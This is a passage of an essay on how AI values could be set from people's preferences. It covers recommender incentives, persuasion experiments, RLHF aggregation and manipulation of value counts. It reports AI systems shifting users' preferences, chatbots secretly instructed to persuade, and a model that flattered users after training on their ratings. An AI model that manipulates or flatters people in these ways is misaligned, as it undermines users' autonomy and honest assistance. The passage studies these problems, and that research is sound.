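| Bob's state that day | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
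| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over *H* days, a system that does nothing earns 10H. A system that shows him conspiracy theories every day loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each later one, so it earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

This is more than 10H whenever *H* is at least 3. Over ten days, the system earns 800 by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and only 100 by leaving him alone. It measures Bob's preferences correctly every day, so better measurement would not help. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems have roughly this incentive when developers train them to maximize clicks over time.

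The result depends on adding up points from two versions of Bob. Someone might object that if the earlier Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored the first day much lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep changing their scores forever.

A system that counted votes would not have to compare how strongly Bob feels before and after being influenced. If Bob approved or disapproved once a day for ten days, the system would get ten approvals by doing nothing and nine by influencing him, so it would leave him alone. But if Bob were naturally hard to please and approved only half the time, the system would get five approvals by doing nothing and nine by influencing him. Counting one vote per day removes the incentive to influence him in the original example, but the incentive returns whenever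 the changed user is easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find problems with all of them. A system that followed Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone if he started in his natural state, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. A system could instead follow a single privileged set of preferences, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, but somebody would have to choose that set. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the user would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing, so the system couldn't show Bob anything.

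They also give another example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she hates being nudged, but once energized, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to continue. Many people who object to what the system does to Bob would be less sure about Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way. A critic who approves of the trainer therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that the system changed what someone wanted. The critic could point out, for instance, that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually good for people.

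### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose to govern how they do it. Their system would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints. It should avoid setting her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, and she should still endorse what happened when she looks back. It should not shift her preferences too far or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

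The limit on shifting preferences works like a budget. Let θₜ stand for her preferences at time *t*. The developer compares what the system is expected to do to them with a baseline, such as having no assistant:

Δ(t) = distance between the expected θₜ with the system and the expected θₜ under the baseline.

Each Δ(t) must stay below a maximum, and their sum over time must stay within the budget.

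Suppose a woman's support for a policy would stay at 20 out of 100 without the assistant, but with it rises to 22, 24 and 26 in successive weeks. Her distances from 20 are 2, 4 and 6, a total of 12. If the maximum distance is 5 and the budget for the total is 10, the system breaks both limits in the third week. Oddly, one good conversation that permanently moved her by two points would use up the same budget in five weeks, even if the assistant never mentioned the policy again, because those two points are added to the total every week.

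The constraint on looking back would not protect Bob, because he would look back as a conspiracy theorist and approve. His protection depends on the influence budget, but Kanwal and Tran leave its size and baseline open. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. They also admit that no intervention is a poor baseline where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

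A defender of raw preferences has reason to like the budget, because it restrains the system without correcting anybody's answers. Kanwal and Tran's goal is less attractive to her, because they want the system to pursue an estimate of a person's true well-being. Nobody can observe true well-being directly, so the estimate could override what the person says they want. But a developer could adopt the budget without the goal.

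### Conversations that persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far chatbots can shift real people's political views. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, they had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

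A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that a message moved people about seven points and a conversation about ten. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Instructing the models to give facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, and worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. But the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Persuasion did not require a huge model either. The researchers raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about six points to nine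 by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model rated most persuasive.

Chatbots can also get people to act on preferences they already have. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (April 2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Chatbots urged some participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. In one experiment, these participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, and in the other they were 19.7 points more likely. In the first experiment, they also gave about eight pence more of a bonus payment to the organization behind the petition.

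The conversations that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, factual arguments were among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the effect on signing was mostly among people who already did.

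A count can therefore change even if nobody's preference does. Suppose 500 people in a town favour a tram and 500 oppose it, and 300 on each side would normally vote. If a chatbot persuades another 64 supporters (12.8% of the 500) to vote, the tram wins by 364 to 300. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition online, so the real effect would probably be smaller. But all 64 votes would be sincere, and nobody would find anything wrong by examining how people came to favour the tram.

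### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In both sets of experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot set up to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

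For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The chatbot was to do this in a sentence or two whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The remaining 632 did too, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

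| Average shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden argument had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. Its effect on the hypothetical vote was too small to distinguish from zero.

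One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news and put suggested topics about money on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

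Low exposure does not explain the whole difference. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never encountered the argument, the estimated effect rose only to 0.068 standard deviations. People whose conversations offered the most openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The hidden argument may have had little effect because it was made only in passing. In a typical conversation where it appeared, the sentences about basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

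Some users also seem to have noticed the bias. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they used it just as much during the experiment. A company that pushed harder might influence users more but lose more customers.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect straight after the conversation, while some of the hidden remarks were weeks old. But even if the open conversation's effect faded to 40% of its original size within a month, as in the British experiment, it would still be about 0.14, or four times the effect of the hidden argument. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, and nobody knows how long either shift lasted.

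The experiment is strong evidence that a company could not easily swing an electorate by adding a paragraph to its chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues chose an issue where they expected opinions to be easy to change, so a hidden argument about abortion would probably have achieved even less. But one percentage point could still decide a very close vote, and they acknowledge that a company could do more by training a model to persuade.

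The results are much less informative about the circularity objection. All three groups used a chatbot, so the experiment could not detect any influence that an ordinary chatbot has on everybody who uses it. People also rarely discuss basic income with a chatbot, but they experience its manners in every conversation. If it always hedges, or always volunteers an opinion, they may come to expect that from any chatbot. The lack of exposure that protected people's views on basic income would not protect their views on how a chatbot should behave, which are the views developers count when they set its values.

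### The same influence on panels and models

If chatbots shape what people want, counting deliberated or counterfactual preferences instead may not remove that influence. Members of a deliberative panel have used chatbots too, and they may consult one between sessions. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Someone who had just heard and argued about 25 claims might feel that she had deliberated, even if several of them were wrong.

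The organizers of a panel can ban chatbots for a weekend, and the briefing and the experts' answers may correct false claims that members picked up from chatbots earlier. But the organizers cannot undo a year in which members got used to how chatbots behave, and members will hardly notice an expectation that they all share.

Chatbot influence is a worse problem for a statistical model of informed preferences than for a raw count of votes. If the well-informed people in the model's survey learned much of what they know from the same chatbot, the model will estimate what everybody would want after hearing the chatbot's account of the issues. It will then assign that view even to people who have never used a chatbot, whereas a raw count would record the votes they actually cast.

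A statistician could try to estimate what people would want if no AI had influenced them. She would then have to decide which influences to remove. If a chatbot corrected Ana's mistake about her heating bill, removing its influence would restore the mistake.

So the objection is a reason to worry about any count, and it does not by itself favour idealization. Newspapers, parents and advertisers have always shaped preferences too, but AI systems are more troubling because one company can use them to influence millions of people in the same direction, like the hypnotist who in effect had ten thousand extra votes. The company may then cite the changed preferences as its reason for carrying on.

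### Ways to break the circle

One remedy is to measure preferences before people use the system. The company that wanted its chatbot to volunteer political opinions would then have to use its first poll, in which only 400 of its 1,000 users agreed. Nobody could accuse the company of manufacturing that result. But if 200 users changed their minds because they found the opinions useful, the company would be holding them to a view they had given up.

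Following earlier preferences can also harm the person who had them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate being one. A system that kept following his first preference would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the same danger across a whole society. In their model, the values that suit people's circumstances drift steadily, and people learn from experience at rate *w*. Each person's assistant keeps a record of her values, updates it at rate λ, and pulls her back towards it with strength α. In the simplest version, she ends up behind her circumstances by

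(α + λ) / (λw) steps.

With the settings Tomašev and colleagues mostly use, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updated its record twice as fast, the lag would fall to 30. The researchers assume this pull rather than measuring it, and also assume that some values fit the times better than others. But their calculation shows why an old survey can become a poor guide, especially if the assistant built on it discourages people from changing.

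Another remedy is to discount the preferences that AI has affected. Suppose 1,000 people vote on basic income after using a chatbot that secretly argued for it, and it passes by 505 to 495. If the chatbot had the effect that Velez and colleagues estimated, it gained about ten votes for basic income, and the proposal would have lost by 495 to 505 without it. But nobody could say which ten people it had persuaded. Their margin of error runs from 1.6 points against basic income to 3.7 points in favour, so the corrected number of yes votes could be anywhere from 468 to 521, and an official who chose a figure from that range would be deciding whether the proposal passed.

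Limiting the influence seems better than either, because it lets people change their minds and leaves their votes alone. Chatbots are also easier to inspect than voters. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot says, so outsiders could look for it by regularly sending the same questions and comparing the answers. If they caught a company using hidden persuasion before a referendum, officials could stop it and, as with the hypnotist, hold the vote again if necessary.

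Someone still has to set the limit, and a strict one would block good influence along with bad. If the programme that taught women in Andhra Pradesh to demand clean water had been an AI system, a strict limit might have stopped it. People could vote on the limit, but AI would already have influenced some of those votes.

Even without an agreed limit, a company could measure how much its product was changing people's minds. The company in the opening example could have switched on political opinions for a random half of its users and asked everyone a year later whether they wanted the feature. If 60% of the users who had it said yes and only 40% of the others did, the feature had probably changed people's minds. The company could publish both figures, let each group try the other version for a month, and ask again.

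## Counting raw preferences to set the values of AI systems

A company that let both groups try both versions would at least be asking them how its chatbot should behave. When companies collect ratings for training, they usually ask a narrower question. In RLHF, a rater reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. The company collects many such choices, trains a second model to predict them, and adjusts the chatbot until it produces replies that the second model scores highly. The process looks a little like an election, since raters state raw preferences and a fixed rule combines them.

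### One score for everybody

The second model, called a reward model, gives each reply a number, *r*. Developers usually fit these numbers with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that a rater picks A over B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is one point higher, it predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. The formula doesn't identify the rater, so if A gets 60% of the choices, the reward model treats the result the same way whether 40% of the raters firmly want B or every rater wavers between the two.

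Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, a reward model trained on unlimited data, with every pair of replies compared equally often, ranks replies as a Borda count would. Halpern traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Zermelo, so the formula had this property long before anyone used it to train a chatbot.

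Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to a political question. Reply A gives an opinion, B sets out both sides and C declines to answer. Sixty raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Raters who prefer it to A | to B | to C | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (opinion) | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B (both sides) | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C (no answer) | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

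A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B wins the Borda count by 140 to 120. If we fix B's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C. The formula then predicts that 58% of raters would pick B over A, although only 40% do. So training pushes the chatbot towards setting out both sides.

That may be a good result, since nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last. But the raters did not choose this rule, and it makes the winner depend on a reply that nobody puts first. If the company had not shown C, A would have won by 60 to 40. So whoever picks the replies to compare has some of the power that Petra had as chair of the cooperative's board. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that several similar replies can change the winner in the same way.

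Developers could instead reweight the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy showed this can make training respect majorities. It also reports a proof that ordinary RLHF respects majorities if only one rater judges each pair, but then the majority on each pair is a single person.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe an imaginary chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. So RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most customers and badly hurts the few who need the money. It's impossible to tell from comparisons alone how much each person has at stake. But an ordinary vote among the same customers would have the same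 result, so the objection applies to any method that counts people equally regardless of their stakes. The example also has a sampling problem, because the customers are richer than students as a whole.

### Raters are not quite voters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. She might be extending the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider. She might be giving evidence, either about a fact or about what her community thinks. Or she might have authority to decide, as a member of a group that represents the public, which is the only one of the three roles that resembles a voter's.

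OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, were extending the researchers' own preferences. They preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If the manager of the cooperative had chosen the voters on heating that way, the vote would not have been democratic. Anthropic's researchers, in a project from the same year, did not screen for agreement and let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But they chose raters largely for the sophistication of their conversations, which is closer to Brennan's exam than to universal suffrage.

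An equal count would have to include people whom no company hires as raters. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) studies whether making the ratings demographically representative moves a model towards what a representative panel wants. Companies would also have to keep the examples on which raters disagree, which are like the close contests in an election. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers often filter out these examples as noise.

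Voters also need to know what they are deciding. Coyne notes that OpenAI told its raters to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Some of the answers may not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum score for harmfulness to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, then gave zero to the same request in different words.

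In one dataset, the more consistent raters judged prompts more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100, and dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A company that drops inconsistent raters is therefore also choosing a stricter chatbot. It could instead ask clearer questions or let raters say they have no preference.

A voter knows that she is voting. But someone who clicks thumbs-up on a reply about her holiday is saying that she liked the reply, and she may not realize that the company could use her click to train a system for everyone else.

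For these reasons, RLHF as companies have usually practised it is not a democratic count, but it could be part of one. Steingrüber and Baum treat RLHF as a technique for putting values into a system, which works equally well whether the values come from experts or the public. The same is true of newer methods in which an AI model rates the outputs by applying written principles. These methods leave no human ratings to count, but the public, or a representative group, could still choose the principles.

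### Liking an answer and wanting a rule

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, partly by using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the few users who tried the new version beforehand seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company concluded that user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

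A rating can leave out some of a person's raw preferences, so this does not prove, as a critic could claim, that companies should not follow them. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to check her letter to the cooperative's board and gives a thumbs-up to a reply that calls it excellent. She may also want chatbots to point out mistakes, including in her own letters. Both are raw preferences, but her click records only the one about the reply and not the one about how an AI system should behave.

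Experiments suggest that people's preferences among chatbots don't always match how accurate or useful the chatbots are. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told one version of a chatbot to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one. Yet people who discussed politics with these chatbots or got feedback from them on emails found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy, since it was also told to point out flaws in people's reasoning. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the flattering one.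 Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

However, people do not want unlimited flattery. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants considered an extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary one already flattered them, so existing models may flatter people about as much as they like.

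Raters' taste for agreement also varies a good deal between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from hired raters at Anthropic and 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on replies. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study differences in values. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The three projects used different people and different conversations, so how they asked the question cannot explain the whole difference.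 But a developer clearly can't learn what people want from whichever ratings happen to be available.

Asking people directly about rules has a weakness too, because it is easy to favour honesty when imagining an assistant correcting someone else's mistakes. A fairer test would let people use a flattering assistant and a frank one for a few weeks, show them which of their own mistakes each one had failed to point out, and then ask which should be the default for everyone.

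### Letting models of voters drive

An earlier proposal did ask people about the conduct itself. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors suggested a way for driverless cars to settle moral dilemmas by voting. They used answers from 1.3 million people on Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. They built a model of each person's preferences from those answers, then combined the models so that a car facing a new dilemma could work out how the voters would probably have decided.

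Nobody could hold a vote in the second before a crash, so some prediction is unavoidable. The models estimate what a person would say now, with her present prejudices and mistakes, not what an idealized version of her would say. But she never cast the vote that a model attributes to her. The website's visitors were also self-selected and did not represent everyone whom a car might hit.

The idea influenced research more than it influenced cars on the road. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Noothigattu and others went on to study in 2020 which conditions from voting theory a learned reward satisfies, and later researchers built on that work to design rewards that satisfy more of them. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum wrote that few systems of this general kind existed and that people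 used them mainly for research.

### Whether an AI system's values coerce anyone

Steingrüber and his co-author Kevin Baum (a different Baum) ask why the public should set an AI system's values at all, if experts could do it. One possible answer is that the public would choose better, but that runs into the evidence about voters' mistakes. They think an argument about coercion is more promising than one about authority, since most AI systems restrict people without giving them orders. The argument needs four claims:

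1. An AI system's values can coerce the people who use it.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Rule by experts could not avoid it.

Steingrüber and Baum illustrate coercion with an assistant that refuses to buy meat. The people who set its values use it to restrict what the customer can do. But if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, they coerce her no more than a vegan supermarket does. If the assistant becomes the only practical way to buy food, they coerce her. So the claim of coercion is true of only some systems, and a company can make it true of its own by driving out competitors.

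The coercion is considered unjustified because reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove which values are correct. Steingrüber and Baum note that someone so uncertain about values should perhaps also be uncertain that coercion is wrong. A person can consistently hold both views, because we can be surer of some moral claims than of others.

Experts could also try to justify their choice without claiming certainty. The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose weighting each moral view by its probability and choosing the action with the best total. Suppose experts think there is a 70% chance that eating meat is harmless and a 30% chance that it is a serious wrong. They count a serious wrong as a loss of ten points, and needlessly refusing to buy the customer meat as a loss of one. Buying the meat then has an expected loss of 3 points and refusing has an expected loss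 of 0.7, so the assistant refuses. If the experts had put the chance of a serious wrong at 5%, it would have bought the meat. The method gives the experts a reason for their decision, but a customer who rejects their probabilities has no more say than before.

It is harder to show that a democratic procedure would justify the coercion. As with any vote, somebody has to set the rules first. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that the only values everybody could accept would be too thin to guide an AI system. Majority voting avoids that problem because it can adopt rules that many people reject, but then the majority coerces the minority. Defenders of the vote have to give that minority the same reasons they would give the 45 members who lost the vote on heating, which are that they had an equal say and can try again. The second reason applies to an AI system only if its developer can and will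 change it after another vote.

The claim that experts could not avoid coercion is the weakest of the four. Experts could make sure that several systems with different values were always available, so that each customer could pick one whose values she accepted. Where customers really have that choice, most of the coercion disappears without a vote. Defenders of raw preferences should find this attractive, because people who choose their own assistants act on their preferences as they are.

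Letting people choose their own assistants, though, protects only the person choosing. A pedestrian doesn't choose the driverless car that hits her, and someone who receives threatening letters isn't helped by being able to choose an assistant that would refuse to write them. The case for deciding collectively is therefore much stronger for what an AI system is allowed to do to other people than for its tone or willingness to discuss politics.

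Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, at least for some uses, with safeguards against monopoly and against systems that all share the same values. Coyne divides the work by question. Companies could decide on a chatbot's style, people with relevant knowledge could judge its accuracy, and a representative group could decide whether it should take sides in political controversies. Most people would accept that a vote is a poor way to set the dose of a medicine. But Coyne's division gives a lot of power to whoever sorts the questions, since a company could label an awkward political question as a matter of style.

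### Rigging the count

Seth Baum warns that even if developers did want to follow the public, somebody who wants a particular result could change whose values count, how the developer measures them, or how it combines them. A developer could include only its allies or ask loaded questions, and outsiders could hack the system or discourage people from taking part. They could also change what people want, for instance with the kind of AI persuasion Hackenburg and Velez studied.

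The hardest cases to detect involve choosing a respectable method for a bad reason. Suppose a company knows that its 100 raters split 60 to 40 over the three replies to the political question. If it wants the chatbot to give opinions, it can say it believes in majority rule. If it would rather avoid controversy, it can praise the Borda count for finding compromises. It can also divide the raters into five regional panels of 20 with one vote each. If three panels contain 11 supporters of B and nine of A, B wins by three panels to two, although A has 60 supporters overall. The best protection is to fix and publish the rule, the panels and the list of replies before rating begins.

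Two of Baum's examples are more troubling for raw preferences in particular. First, counting everyone now alive gives less weight to peoples who have suffered mass killing. Indigenous peoples in the Americas would have far more votes today if there had been no genocide. Someone could add votes for the missing people, but would have to guess how they would have voted. Second, if AI systems ever got votes, their owners could win by copying them.

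Baum concludes that designers need an ethical standard for judging manipulation, and that this standard cannot come from the count because it helps determine the count's result. Baum is right about the starting rules, and the point applies equally to coherent extrapolated volition, which Baum lists among the approaches open to manipulation. But once a fair count exists, the people counted can vote to improve it, as electorates did when they extended the vote to women.

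### What a ranking leaves out

Another objection is that preferences record too little of what people care about. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who puts her career before her friends may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and her ranking is the same either way. It also leaves out her reasons. If one group ranks free speech above the removal of harmful posts and another does the opposite, a developer who sees only the rankings might think the groups differ only in taste, as people do over ice cream flavors.

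This matters more for AI than for most elections. A vote on heating settles how the cooperative pays for heating, but a chatbot has to apply what it learned from ratings to situations that no rater considered. Bao and colleagues add that a single score lets a high rating on one value make up for a low rating on another. A reply with nine points for helpfulness and two for safety beats a reply with five for each. Kazeev and Phan's floor would prevent some of these trades, as would a rule that people had voted for separately.

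Ballots also leave out reasons, and democracies make up for this with public debate and written laws. People could do the same for AI by debating and voting on written principles. Edelman and colleagues doubt this is enough, because slogans can capture vague principles and developers must keep patching the principles as new cases arise. They propose "thick" models of value, which would separate lasting values from passing tastes and addictions and record how a person's values support each other. They accept that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

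Such a model would not have to rank values, but somebody would have to decide which of a person's wants are values. If a man talks to a chatbot every evening, a developer would have to decide whether he values its company or can't stop talking to it. This is the same problem as Jim and his detective novels, but the developer would face it for every user.

The answer depends on whether people can correct the model. In one of Edelman and colleagues' examples, an assistant infers that a user asking about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. If it asks her and she agrees, the developer has a fuller record of what she wants. If it never asks, it is doing what the manager did when he counted Ana as supporting rule B.
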